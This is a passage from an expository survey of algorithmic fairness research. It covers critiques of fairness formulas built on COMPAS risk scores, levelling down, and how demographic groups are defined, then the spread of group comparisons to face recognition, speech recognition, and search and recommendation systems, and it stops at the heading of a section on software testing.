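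Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that fairness is a property of a court or an employer, not of the software it uses. They said computer scientists miss this because they are taught from the start to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. They named five "traps" that this habit leads to, using risk scores for defendants awaiting trial as their main example. Two of the paper's five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formula.

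People fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose that in both group A and group B, a tool wrongly flags 20% of the defendants who would not reoffend. Judges treat the flags as advice, and they detain everyone flagged in A but overrule half of the wrong flags in B. As a result, 20% of the defendants in A who would not reoffend go to jail, compared with 10% in B, although the tool's false positive rates are equal. Real judges also depart inconsistently from the scores such tools produce.

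The portability trap comes from reusing a tool where its assumptions no longer hold. The same code can predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or be arrested again, and programmers admire code that works everywhere. But an employer who interviews an unsuitable applicant loses an hour, while a court that wrongly flags a defendant as likely to be arrested again may lock that person up. A module that equalises one kind of error may suit one setting but not the other. Selbst and colleagues compare this to electrical equipment that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed because they had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for the electricity.

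In the formalism trap, researchers mistake a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. It is illegal to fire a worker because of her race but usually legal to fire her for being late. She loses her job either way, so no statistic about outcomes captures the difference. Fairness also depends on context and is politically contested, so anyone who writes one version into code takes a side in that argument.

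A new tool can also change the people who use it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Criminal sentences serve at least seven purposes, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score measures only the danger of another offence, and a judge who sees the score every day may come to give it more weight than other considerations.

The last is the solutionism trap, the assumption that the best answer involves technology. If defendants miss court dates mainly because they are poor, paying their bus fares might help more than a fairer score.

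Selbst and colleagues advised designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in whatever they model and test. An auditor can do this with the existing formulas by comparing those whom judges detained instead of those whom the tool flagged. The framing trap is therefore a mistake in applying the formulas, while the formalism trap is a problem with the formulas themselves. The formalism trap also applies to rival definitions such as individual fairness and counterfactual fairness, because they too are attempts to settle a political argument with an equation.

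### Equal error rates and unequal thresholds

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, attacked the formulas on statistical grounds. They would first estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people of equal risk equally, whatever their group. This generally produces unequal error rates, as some invented figures show:

| | Group A | Group B |
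|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk of reoffending | 400 | 600 |
| Defendants with a 40% risk | 200 | 100 |
| Defendants with a 60% risk | 400 | 300 |
| Would not reoffend | 640 | 720 |
| Would not reoffend, but detained if the threshold is 50% | 160 (25%) | 120 (17%) |

The court applies the same threshold to everybody, but the false positive rate is higher in A because more people in A are above the threshold. To equalise the rates, the court could also detain the 100 people in B with a 40% risk. That adds 60 false positives and raises B's rate to 180 of 720, or 25%. But the 200 people in A with the same risk would go free. Alternatively, the court could release a third of the people in A with a 60% risk and keep detaining everyone in B with that risk.

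Both changes also make the court's decisions worse by its own standard. If detaining someone does harm c and preventing a crime does good b, detaining a person with risk r has a net benefit of rb − c. This is positive only if r is above c/b, so a threshold of 50% means that preventing one crime justifies two detentions. Detaining the 100 people in B prevents 40 crimes, which is enough to justify only 80 detentions.

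Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. A double standard is a difference in the threshold, or margin, applied to each group. An error rate averages over everyone beyond the threshold, including people far from it, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed in the group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel tested the argument on the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed the best threshold for detention was a 25% risk of such an arrest. Equal false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, but in its discussion white defendants face the stricter rule.) White defendants with a 20% risk would go to jail unnecessarily, while black defendants with a 30% risk would go free. Since most victims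 of violence know their attacker, black neighbourhoods would suffer most of the resulting crimes.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also disputed the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates reward a decision-maker for collecting better data, because a court could also equalize the rates by using less informative scores for one group. In Broward County the scores ranked black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants. If you picked one black defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the first had the higher score 76% of the time, compared with 75% for white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of black defendants less informative, the false positive rate for black defendants fell. It matched the white rate once the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than a coin toss.

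A group's false positive rate can even fall because the authorities treat the group worse. Suppose police begin to arrest people in group A for minor drug offences, and the court releases 360 of them who are low-risk and would not reoffend. Group A still has 160 false positives, but it now has 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend instead of 640, so the rate drops from 25% to 16% even though nobody in A is better off.

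The single threshold is an equal standard only if the risk estimates are right, and estimates based on arrests may not be. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest predicting violent offences, for which arrests are probably less skewed. They also accept different thresholds where a decision harms some people more than others, or where it affects third parties, for example when a diverse class benefits all its students.

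Even with perfect estimates, a harmless person in A runs a 25% risk of jail and a harmless person in B a 17% risk. The false positive rate measures that burden correctly, and people can reasonably object to the burden. The argument from infra-marginality refutes two common uses of the formula, as proof that a court has a double standard and as a constraint that the court must satisfy, but it doesn't show that the burden is unimportant.

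Corbett-Davies and Goel were equally critical of two rival criteria. Calibration would not stop a bank from judging applicants only by postcode. Suppose 30% of borrowers in a mostly black district default, regardless of race. If the bank gives everyone there a score of 30%, the score is calibrated, and the bank can turn away a black applicant whose income and credit history put her risk of default at 5%. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

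The other alternative to comparing groups is to ignore protected attributes. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A judge who relies on the score and ignores sex therefore jails some women who are less dangerous than men he releases. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its supreme court accepted this in 2016.

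Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, went further and rejected the whole approach. They argued that group, individual and causal definitions all amount to making outcomes similar across groups. They included individual fairness because its measure of how similar two people are has to come from some prior idea of fairness. Where groups really differ, they wrote, making outcomes similar reduces accuracy. They added that the larger the difference, the less reason there is to use machine learning, because a quota would achieve the same result.

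This is a strong argument against demographic parity but not against every comparison between groups. A tool that makes no errors has equal error rates however much the groups differ, so accuracy and equalized odds can improve together. Poe and El Mestari also recommend using a more representative sample to correct inaccurate results, but that would not help where the data record arrests rather than crimes.

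### Parity by making somebody worse off

Two rates become equal if the lower one rises or the higher one falls. Philosophers call the second case levelling down, and use it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that common fairness methods routinely level down.

They imagined a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients. Suppose that 100 black and 100 white patients will develop the disease, and that the program flags 60 of the black patients and 80 of the white patients. Its designers can make it flag more black patients when it is unsure, which raises the 60 to 70 but leads to some unnecessary scans. If going any further would produce an unacceptable number of false alarms, the designers can satisfy equal opportunity only by lowering the figure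 for white patients to 70 as well. The program then misses ten more white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any black patients.

Methods raise some predictions in the worse-off group and lower some in the better-off group because researchers design them to make the groups equal with the least possible loss of accuracy. Changing the predictions about which the model is least confident reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these. Raising only the worse-off group would mean changing predictions about which the model is more confident.

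Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on a standard set of census records, using larger decision trees so that the model could distinguish between the sexes. They tried three fairness criteria, and each time the rate being equalized rose for one sex and fell for the other. It fell for men under demographic parity and equal true positive rates, and for women under equal true negative rates. An example from IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, showed the same pattern. Users would not normally notice this, because researchers tend to report only the gap between the groups instead of the rate for each.

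Levelling down can be justified. In 2004 Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay residents saw this as support. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. This also treated everyone equally, but it expressed contempt for black residents. The Supreme Court allowed the closures in 1971. Mittelstadt and colleagues would accept levelling down where it removes an entrenched privilege or puts pressure on an institution to change. They doubt that a developer who runs a toolkit has either purpose.

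Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint. Instead of requiring two rates to be equal, the designer requires

rate in group g ≥ k, for every group g

where the rate might be the share of cancers found and k is the lowest acceptable value. Lowering the rate of a better-off group does nothing to satisfy this. On the census records, the researchers raised k step by step. The rate at which the model selected women rose until it reached the men's rate, and from then on both rose together. The price was lower accuracy than ordinary demographic parity at the same degree of equality. They drew these curves from the data used to train the model, so results on new people would be less tidy.

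A floor does not by itself protect a group that is already above it. With a floor of 70%, a program that finds 80% of white patients' cancers may be allowed to find only 70% if doing so improves accuracy. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a toolkit that can impose such floors, acknowledges this problem and adds a setting to prevent it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) raises a similar objection to maximin, the rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group. Because the rule is applied to groups rather than individuals, a group's average can rise while its poorest members lose.

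Baumann proposed in 2025 to combine equality with a separate baseline for each group, so that no group does worse than it would have done without any fairness rule. This excludes levelling down by definition. In the cancer example, the hospital would also have to find 80 of the black patients' cancers, and if its data do not allow this without unacceptable trade-offs, it cannot satisfy the rule.

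Scarcity limits all these remedies. If a hospital has 500 scans and uses them all, giving one group an extra scan takes one away from another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates this unavoidable loss from the loss a method causes by changing the total number of people it selects. Mittelstadt and colleagues want hospitals to pay for more scans, which is a budget decision rather than a modelling one.

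Levelling down is an objection to making equality a target. It is a weak objection to an auditor who measures a gap and publishes both groups' rates, because readers can then see which rate changed.

### Who counts as a group

Every formula so far assumes that someone has already sorted people into groups. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, published in 2020, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that causal models misunderstand what such groups are. An analyst who tests for counterfactual fairness treats sex as a single trait that causes other things, such as a career break. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann held that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. If others expect a woman to look after the children because she is a woman, her sex is not a separate trait that the analyst can change without changing the meaning of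 everything else.

Alex Hanna and colleagues made a related argument about race the same year, in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They argued that researchers wrongly treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a relation between groups in a society with a particular history. Race also has several dimensions, so a man may choose one race on a census form, look like another to a police officer, and be listed as a third in court records.

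The first argument weakens counterfactual fairness more than it weakens a plain comparison of groups. A landlord doesn't need a theory of what race is to turn away people he takes to be black, and an auditor doesn't need one to count them. But the auditor must record the relevant attribute, which here is the race the landlord took each applicant to be. For a medical tool, it might be ancestry or the district where a patient lives.

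Researchers seldom explain what they recorded. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) covers 60 full papers on fairness that mentioned race, all from the conference's first three years, 2018 to 2020. Abdu read and coded every paper. In their analysis, 24 used no racial categories, 12 left the categories abstract, and 24 named specific ones.

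Those 24 papers sorted people in 14 different ways. Eleven used black and white or close equivalents, and eight used more than two races. None used the exact categories of the US census. Only three explained what they did with people of more than one race: one had a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice. Some reasons were purely technical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. One paper had no data on any sensitive attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no column in the dataset instead.

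Such choices can decide whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 76 of 100 white applicants, 60 of 100 black applicants, and 40 of 50 applicants who are both. If an auditor leaves out the last group, the black selection rate is 79% of the white rate, and the employer fails. If the auditor counts them as black, the black selection rate rises to 100 of 150, which is 88% of the white rate, and the employer passes.

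*(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) found similar habits in a larger sample. It covered 139 papers from FAccT and AIES, published between 2018 and 2022, that contained both a formal definition of fairness and a decision made by a model. Gender, race and age were the most common attributes, and researchers usually split each into two groups. Even when a dataset had a third gender category, most papers dropped it from the analysis. Almost 90% of the papers did not define their labels, and a fifth of those that studied age did not give the age ranges. Readers could rarely tell whether people had described themselves or somebody else had classified them.

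These figures describe the more mathematical part of the two conferences, and both studies stop before FAccT's recent growth. Abdu and colleagues also point out that different settings may call for different categories, so variety is not a fault in itself, but it is a fault that readers cannot check a paper's choice of categories.

Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, concluded that no choice of groups is right everywhere. They drew on the mathematician Richard von Mises, who called a sequence random if its frequencies stay the same when you pick out part of it by some rule. Similarly, a tool satisfies demographic parity if its selection rate stays the same when you pick out the members of a group. In both cases somebody has to decide which ways of picking count, because this can't be derived from mathematics.

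Most alternatives also depend on group labels. Setting a minimum rate for every group requires them, as does checking whether a score is calibrated for each group. Individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, doesn't require them, but choosing how to measure similarity raises the same dispute about groups. A court can apply a single threshold to COMPAS scores without knowing anyone's sex, but it then repeats the mistake of overestimating women's risk of reoffending.

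### Procedure, power and whether to build

Two groups can get equal outcomes even when their members are treated unequally. For example, a bank might give savings less weight for women than for men, and years in a job more weight. If the two biases cancel out, the bank approves equal shares of women and men. But a woman with good savings and a new job can still be refused a loan that a man with the same savings and job would get.

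Ferrara's 2026 thesis includes a test for this. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. A second program, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", predicts each person's group from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. This standard is demanding because, if women have spent fewer years in their jobs than men, the contributions of job tenure will differ between them even when the bank applies one formula to everybody. The inspector may then predict a person's sex from an input that the bank can justify using.

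Another method in the thesis allows for such inputs. It adjusts both the ranking and the protected attribute for the factors an auditor accepts as relevant, then tests whether the two are still linked. In effect, it checks whether equally qualified people from different groups rank equally. The auditor must still decide which factors are relevant, much as a judge does when an employer defends a practice as a business necessity.

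Neither method gives a refused applicant a reason for the decision or a way to appeal it. The FAT/ML principles listed explanation and redress separately from fairness, and group statistics, accuracy, calibration and a single threshold don't provide either one.

Comparing the people a system judges also leaves out the people who run it. Selbst and colleagues describe how organisations use new technology in existing power struggles. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians argued over who could operate the machine and interpret its results. Similarly, a risk score may shift authority from judges to the company that wrote it without changing the error rates for black and white defendants. Companies also have far more say than defendants in which definition of fairness becomes standard. Selbst and colleagues warned researchers that they could become "accidental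 kingmakers" by listening mainly to people they already knew.

The gap between groups can also be zero whether the harm is small or large, which was the point of the mulching satire. One court might jail 5% of harmless defendants in every group, and another might jail 40%. A minimum standard does better here because it limits the harm itself, but it covers only harms that somebody has thought to measure. Statistics can help people decide whether a court should score defendants at all, but they can't settle the question under any definition of fairness, because the answer depends on what the court would do otherwise and on what punishment is for.

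### A reason to investigate

The argument for comparing groups is that some harms can't be seen any other way. A woman who receives a COMPAS score of 7 cannot tell from her own file that the number overstates her risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the error by plotting women's reoffending against men's. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise call parity measures a "helpful warning" when people use them only for diagnosis, but they object to using them to choose which model to deploy.

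A warning has to lead to further questions, because the same gap can have several causes that need different remedies. Suppose a court finds that its false positive rate is higher in group A:

| Possible cause | What an investigator could check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The court detains people in A at a lower risk | Whether released defendants just below the line reoffend less often in A than in B | Use one threshold |
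| Police record more of the offences in A | Whether the gap shrinks for violent crime, where arrests depend less on patrols | Predict a different outcome |
| The same score stands for a lower risk in A | How often people with each score reoffend, group by group | Let the model take group into account |
| More people in A really are at high risk | Whether the base rates still differ after the other checks | Help people in A before they reach court, or detain fewer people in both groups |

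A rule that equalised the false positive rates would apply the same correction in all four cases. In the COMPAS data, where base rates account for most of the gap, an investigator would start by checking how much the arrest records reflect policing.

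## How did research on vision, speech, search and software take up the comparison?

By 2020, researchers in face recognition, speech, search engines and software testing were comparing how their systems treated different groups. Some had adopted the comparison from FAT/ML and the conference that followed it, while others had been making it before either existed. Similarity alone can't establish who borrowed it, because anyone with records of errors and sex can compare error rates by sex.

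Work that predates the first FAT/ML meeting in December 2014 could not have borrowed from it. For later work, the usual evidence of borrowing is a citation, although researchers sometimes cite a famous paper without using it. A citation is stronger evidence if the same people published in both fields, or if one field uses datasets or programs from the other. Repeated wording is convincing when it includes an accidental detail that two writers would be unlikely to produce independently.

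### The fairness sentence and its copies

Under the FAT/ML principles, developers were to avoid "discriminatory or unjust impacts when comparing across different demographics". Exact repetitions of that wording are hard to find. In the clearest example, a paper on smartwatches and fitness trackers called *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023) repeat it almost word for word, including the two examples, race and sex. They attribute it to "FAccT/ML", which combines the names of the old workshop and the renamed conference but was never the name of an event. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, one of the team, was also a lead author of the ACM's 2022 principles.

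Yfantidou and colleagues analysed MyHeart Counts, a US study of heart health with 50,000 participants, of whom 4,920 shared basic data such as step counts. A model used 48 hours of steps to predict the next day's total, as an app might to set a goal. Biases affected women and people with diabetes, joint problems or high blood pressure most. To apply the popular fairness formulas, the team split every attribute in two, for example into white and non-white, and called the larger group "privileged". People with an unhealthy weight counted as privileged because they were the majority. The team warned that the label need not match privilege in real life.

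Papers more often echo the FAT/ML principles loosely. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) paraphrases their opening, about a human always being responsible, and keeps a remark that "this document" aims to guide developers and product managers. The remark fits the FAT/ML text but not a literature review, so the borrowing is clear. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) says that algorithms should not produce "unjust, discriminatory, or disparate consequences" and credits Shin and Park, whose 2019 article has fairness, accountability and transparency in its title. A link to FAT/ML is likely, but the wording alone doesn't prove it.

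Other authors adopted the community's name without the comparison. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) applies the label FAT\* to 32 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups, a set that does not include FAT/ML's own principles. *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management* explicitly takes its definitions from the FAccT literature. It also calls the field "slightly paradoxical" because its researchers build technical checks for values that are themselves ambiguous.

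Definitions of fairness can become less exact as they spread to other fields. Emmanuel and Mitrofanova (2022), in *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography*, used Russian survey data to predict divorce, religiosity and first employment. They describe the COMPAS dispute and cite the standard papers, but they treat predictive parity as another name for individual fairness, and they use "statistical parity" to mean equal error rates instead of equal rates of decisions. In their own test, they call a model unfair if a sensitive feature, such as sex, is among the ten that matter most to its predictions, without comparing groups.

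Researchers in other fields borrowed the formulas and the words "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency" far more often than the sentence. Some also acknowledged that they had started late. *(Un)fair devices* (2023), a review of wearable and mobile computing, notes that other research communities had already begun looking for ways to report data and models fairly. *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) screened 90 papers published between 2017 and 2022 at a conference on mobile devices and found 14 to review in depth.

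### Faces

Face recognition researchers were comparing accuracy across demographic groups before FAT/ML existed. In 2011, Phillips and colleagues reported that algorithms from Western countries were more accurate on white faces and algorithms from East Asia were more accurate on East Asian faces. In 2012, Klare and colleagues found that systems of the kind US police used were less accurate for women, black people and people aged 18 to 30. In 2015, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tested nine programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

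In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) set out to fill this gap. They cite both traditions and say they followed NIST's precedent in measuring accuracy for men and women. From the fairness literature, they cite Hardt and colleagues, ProPublica and work by Friedler, who edited the volume in which the paper appeared.

"Gender Shades" used a new test collection because existing ones contained too few darker-skinned people. Two that it checked were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned. The new collection contained the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which were chosen because many of their members were women. The paper recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick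 scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru submitted the portraits to programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group whose sex the program got wrong. (The paper describes the figure as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals add up only on this reading.)

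| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have thought all three programs usable. Darker women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Comparing skin types alone would also have been misleading, because Face++ was slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. The year before, Kearns and colleagues had used an imaginary classifier to make the same point about combined groups.

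The European portraits were sharper than most of the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African parliament, whose photographs were uniform and whose members had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there except on darker women, of whom it misclassified 23.8%. This is good evidence that picture quality did not explain the gap, but the subset had only 27 lighter women, and no errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Buolamwini and Gebru were also cautious about the cause, since darker skin might go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data.

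A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the companies again. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, with the largest drop at Face++. IBM's program still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's programs, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5%.

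The contrast suggests that publicity worked, but this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos had performed in 2017, and the three named companies knew which photographs they would be tested on. Microsoft later took a different approach, announcing in 2022 that it would stop offering to guess people's sex from their faces.

In December 2019 NIST published its own report on demographic effects in face recognition, and pointed out that recognising a person is a different task from guessing their sex. Patrick Grother and two colleagues had tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. A face recognition algorithm calculates how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the similarity is above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, matching photographs of different people (a false match) or failing to match photographs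 of the same person (a false non-match).

With the same threshold for everyone, false match rates were often 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. They were also higher for women than for men. False non-match rates differed much less. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, as Phillips and colleagues would have predicted. This suggests that training data contributed to the gap, though NIST did not try to prove a cause. The most accurate algorithms tended to have the smallest differences.

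Face recognition escapes some of the trouble with COMPAS. The tester knows for certain who is in each photograph, whereas an arrest is a poor record of a crime. The tester can also give every group the same proportion of genuine pairs, and with equal base rates the criteria that conflict for defendants no longer conflict. But the errors are so rare that the choice between subtracting and dividing becomes important. Pereira and Marcel, at the Idiap institute in Switzerland, proposed a score based on differences:

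1 − [α × (largest gap in false match rates) + (1 − α) × (largest gap in false non-match rates)]

NIST proposed one based on ratios:

(highest ÷ lowest false match rate)^α × (highest ÷ lowest false non-match rate)^β

Suppose an algorithm falsely matches 1 pair in 10,000 in one group and 50 in 10,000 in another, the groups have equal false non-match rates, and each weight is one half. A perfect result on either score is 1. The first score is 0.998, while the second is about 7 because one group's risk of a false match is 50 times the other's. If a group has no false matches, that ratio is undefined.

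*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) found both scores hard to interpret when applied to real error rates. It proposes a third, based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Its introduction cites COMPAS and the "mathematically incompatible" definitions of fairness, so by then biometrics specialists were drawing on the machine-learning debate as well as their own tradition.

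NIST still runs the tests and publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth for newly submitted algorithms. Since 2024 an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, has set out how to measure and report differences between such groups. In 2025 Sony researchers published FHIBE, a collection of more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories. Unlike the parliamentarians, these people consented, were paid and described themselves.

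### Speech

A program that transcribes speech doesn't approve or refuse anybody, so it has no false positives in the sense used for loans. Engineers have long measured it by its word error rate:

(words substituted + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

If a driver says "turn left at the next light" and the program writes "turn left at next flight", it has dropped one word and changed another. That is two errors in six words, so the word error rate is 33%.

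Speech researchers had long compared error rates between groups of speakers. Martine Adda-Decker and Lori Lamel reported in 2005 that recognisers of French and English broadcasts did somewhat better with women than with men. In 2017 Rachael Tatman tested YouTube's automatic captions on speakers of several English dialects and found that they were least accurate for Scottish speakers. She presented the work at Ethics in NLP, a workshop that language-processing researchers had started for their own field.

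In 2020, Allison Koenecke and nine colleagues published *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, the study that made the subject widely known. They cut nearly 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans into short snippets. They matched the snippets so that the two groups of speakers had similar ages and the same balance of men and women, then ran the snippets through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

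The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five programs showed the gap. Microsoft's had the fewest errors, with rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the most, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate of the four combinations of race and sex. The team considered a transcript useless if at least half the words were wrong, which was true for more than a fifth of the snippets from black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

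A speech recogniser has one component that identifies sounds and another that estimates which words are likely to follow each other. The higher error rate for black speakers might have come from grammar that was rare in the second component's training data. To test this, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that black and white speakers had both said in identical words. The error rate was still about twice as high for the black speakers, which suggests that the cause was pronunciation and rhythm, and that the training data included too few recordings of black speakers. Among black speakers, errors increased with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in their speech.

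The white speakers all came from California, and the black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, New York, so some of the gap may reflect region rather than race. It is also unclear which groups should be compared, since a recogniser responds to dialect, and not every black American speaks the dialect in these recordings.

The paper is linked to the fairness community through its senior author, Sharad Goel, who two years earlier had criticised the use of equal error rates as a constraint on courts. He objected that such rates depend on how risk is distributed. That objection has little force in speech recognition, because nobody's speech has a true probability of being "turn left", and a better recogniser can lower one group's errors without raising another's.

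At FAccT, the community's own conference, Koenecke and others reported in 2024 that OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, had transcribed whole phrases that no one had said in about 1% of the recordings they tested. This happened somewhat more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that leaves long pauses in their speech. The word error rate counts a made-up threat of violence the same as any other added words, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the harm.

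By 2025 developers could compete on the comparison. ASR-FAIRBENCH, a public leaderboard presented that year at Interspeech, the main conference on speech technology, ranks speech recognisers by a score that combines accuracy with equality between groups. It uses recordings that Meta collected from nearly 600 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own age, sex, ethnicity and first language. Because a combined score doesn't show which of its two parts improved, levelling down can go unnoticed.

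### Search results and recommendations

The formulas for loans assume that each person gets a yes or a no, but a search engine ranks everyone on a list. Most users look only at the top, and raising one item lowers another. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich, who had helped organise the Dagstuhl seminar where the FAT/ML principles originated, adapted demographic parity to rankings in 2016 by checking it repeatedly, among the first ten results, the first twenty and so on.

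Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims replaced the decision with exposure, an estimate of how much attention a position gets, in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018). A common assumption is that position j gets

1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

so the first place counts 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. In their example, an employer searches for candidates and finds six. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A search engine that sorts by relevance puts the men first. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03.

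One of their remedies makes exposure proportional to merit:

exposure of A ÷ relevance of A = exposure of B ÷ relevance of B

The women's relevance is 96% of the men's, so their exposure should be 96% of the men's too. No single order of the six people is guaranteed to achieve this, but a mixture of orders can. If the engine puts the men first in 53% of searches and the women first in the rest, average exposure is about 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. Each user sees an ordinary list, and exposure is fair only when averaged over many searches. The method also relies on the relevance scores, which may come from biased clicks.

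Robin Burke argued at the Halifax FAT/ML workshop in 2017 that a recommender has to be fair both to the people who receive suggestions and to the people whose goods or work it suggests. Serving all users equally well does not help an unknown musician whom the program never suggests. At the first FAT\* conference, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues reported that film and music recommenders served some groups of users, by age and sex, better than others.

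Here the borrowing is well documented. Ekstrand had co-organised FATREC in 2017, the workshop that took its name from FAT/ML, and he and Burke co-wrote the field's main monograph, *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021). It cites papers from FAT\* and FAccT beside the US housing department's rule on disparate impact. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) cites the papers on counterfactual and subgroup fairness. It also cites an older source, a 1984 report by Rajendra Jain and colleagues at the Digital Equipment Corporation on dividing the capacity of a computer network. Their index for n users who receive amounts x₁ to xₙ is

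(x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ [n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)]

and equals 1 when all receive the same. Applied to the average exposures of 0.71 and 0.39, it gives 0.92, which sounds nearly fair. The index has no place for race, sex or merit. Engineers had a mathematics of fair shares long before FAT/ML, and what they took from it was the question of who the users were.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which NIST gives research teams the same search problem, ran a track on fair ranking from 2019 to 2022, with Ekstrand again among the organisers. In the first two years, teams reordered lists of scientific papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar. The same query came up many times, so teams could spread exposure over the repeated lists. In 2019 the organisers didn't reveal beforehand which groups of authors they would compare, so teams couldn't tune their programs to one known division, as companies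 could after *Gender Shades*. The organisers later grouped authors by how often others had cited them and by the wealth of the countries where they worked.

For 2021 the organisers turned to Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors need lists of articles to improve. They had to decide how much exposure articles about each part of the world deserved, and they averaged a region's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world's population. If 5% of the relevant articles concerned Africa, where about 18% of people live, the target would be 11.5%. The average isn't derived from any theorem, but it is a reasonable compromise. Using only the share of articles would have preserved Wikipedia's existing gaps, while using only the share of population would have ignored how many relevant articles existed.

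Some companies have used such methods. LinkedIn engineers described in 2019 how their search tool for recruiters reorders candidates so that the share of women near the top matches their share among those who fit the search. They reported nearly three times as many searches with representative results, and no loss on the company's business measures. But *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), an interview study of how people at large technology companies approach the fairness of recommenders, found that those interviewed struggled to define fairness where users and providers had competing interests, and to find time to work on it. Koenecke, who led the speech study, co-wrote the paper.

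### Fairness as a software test

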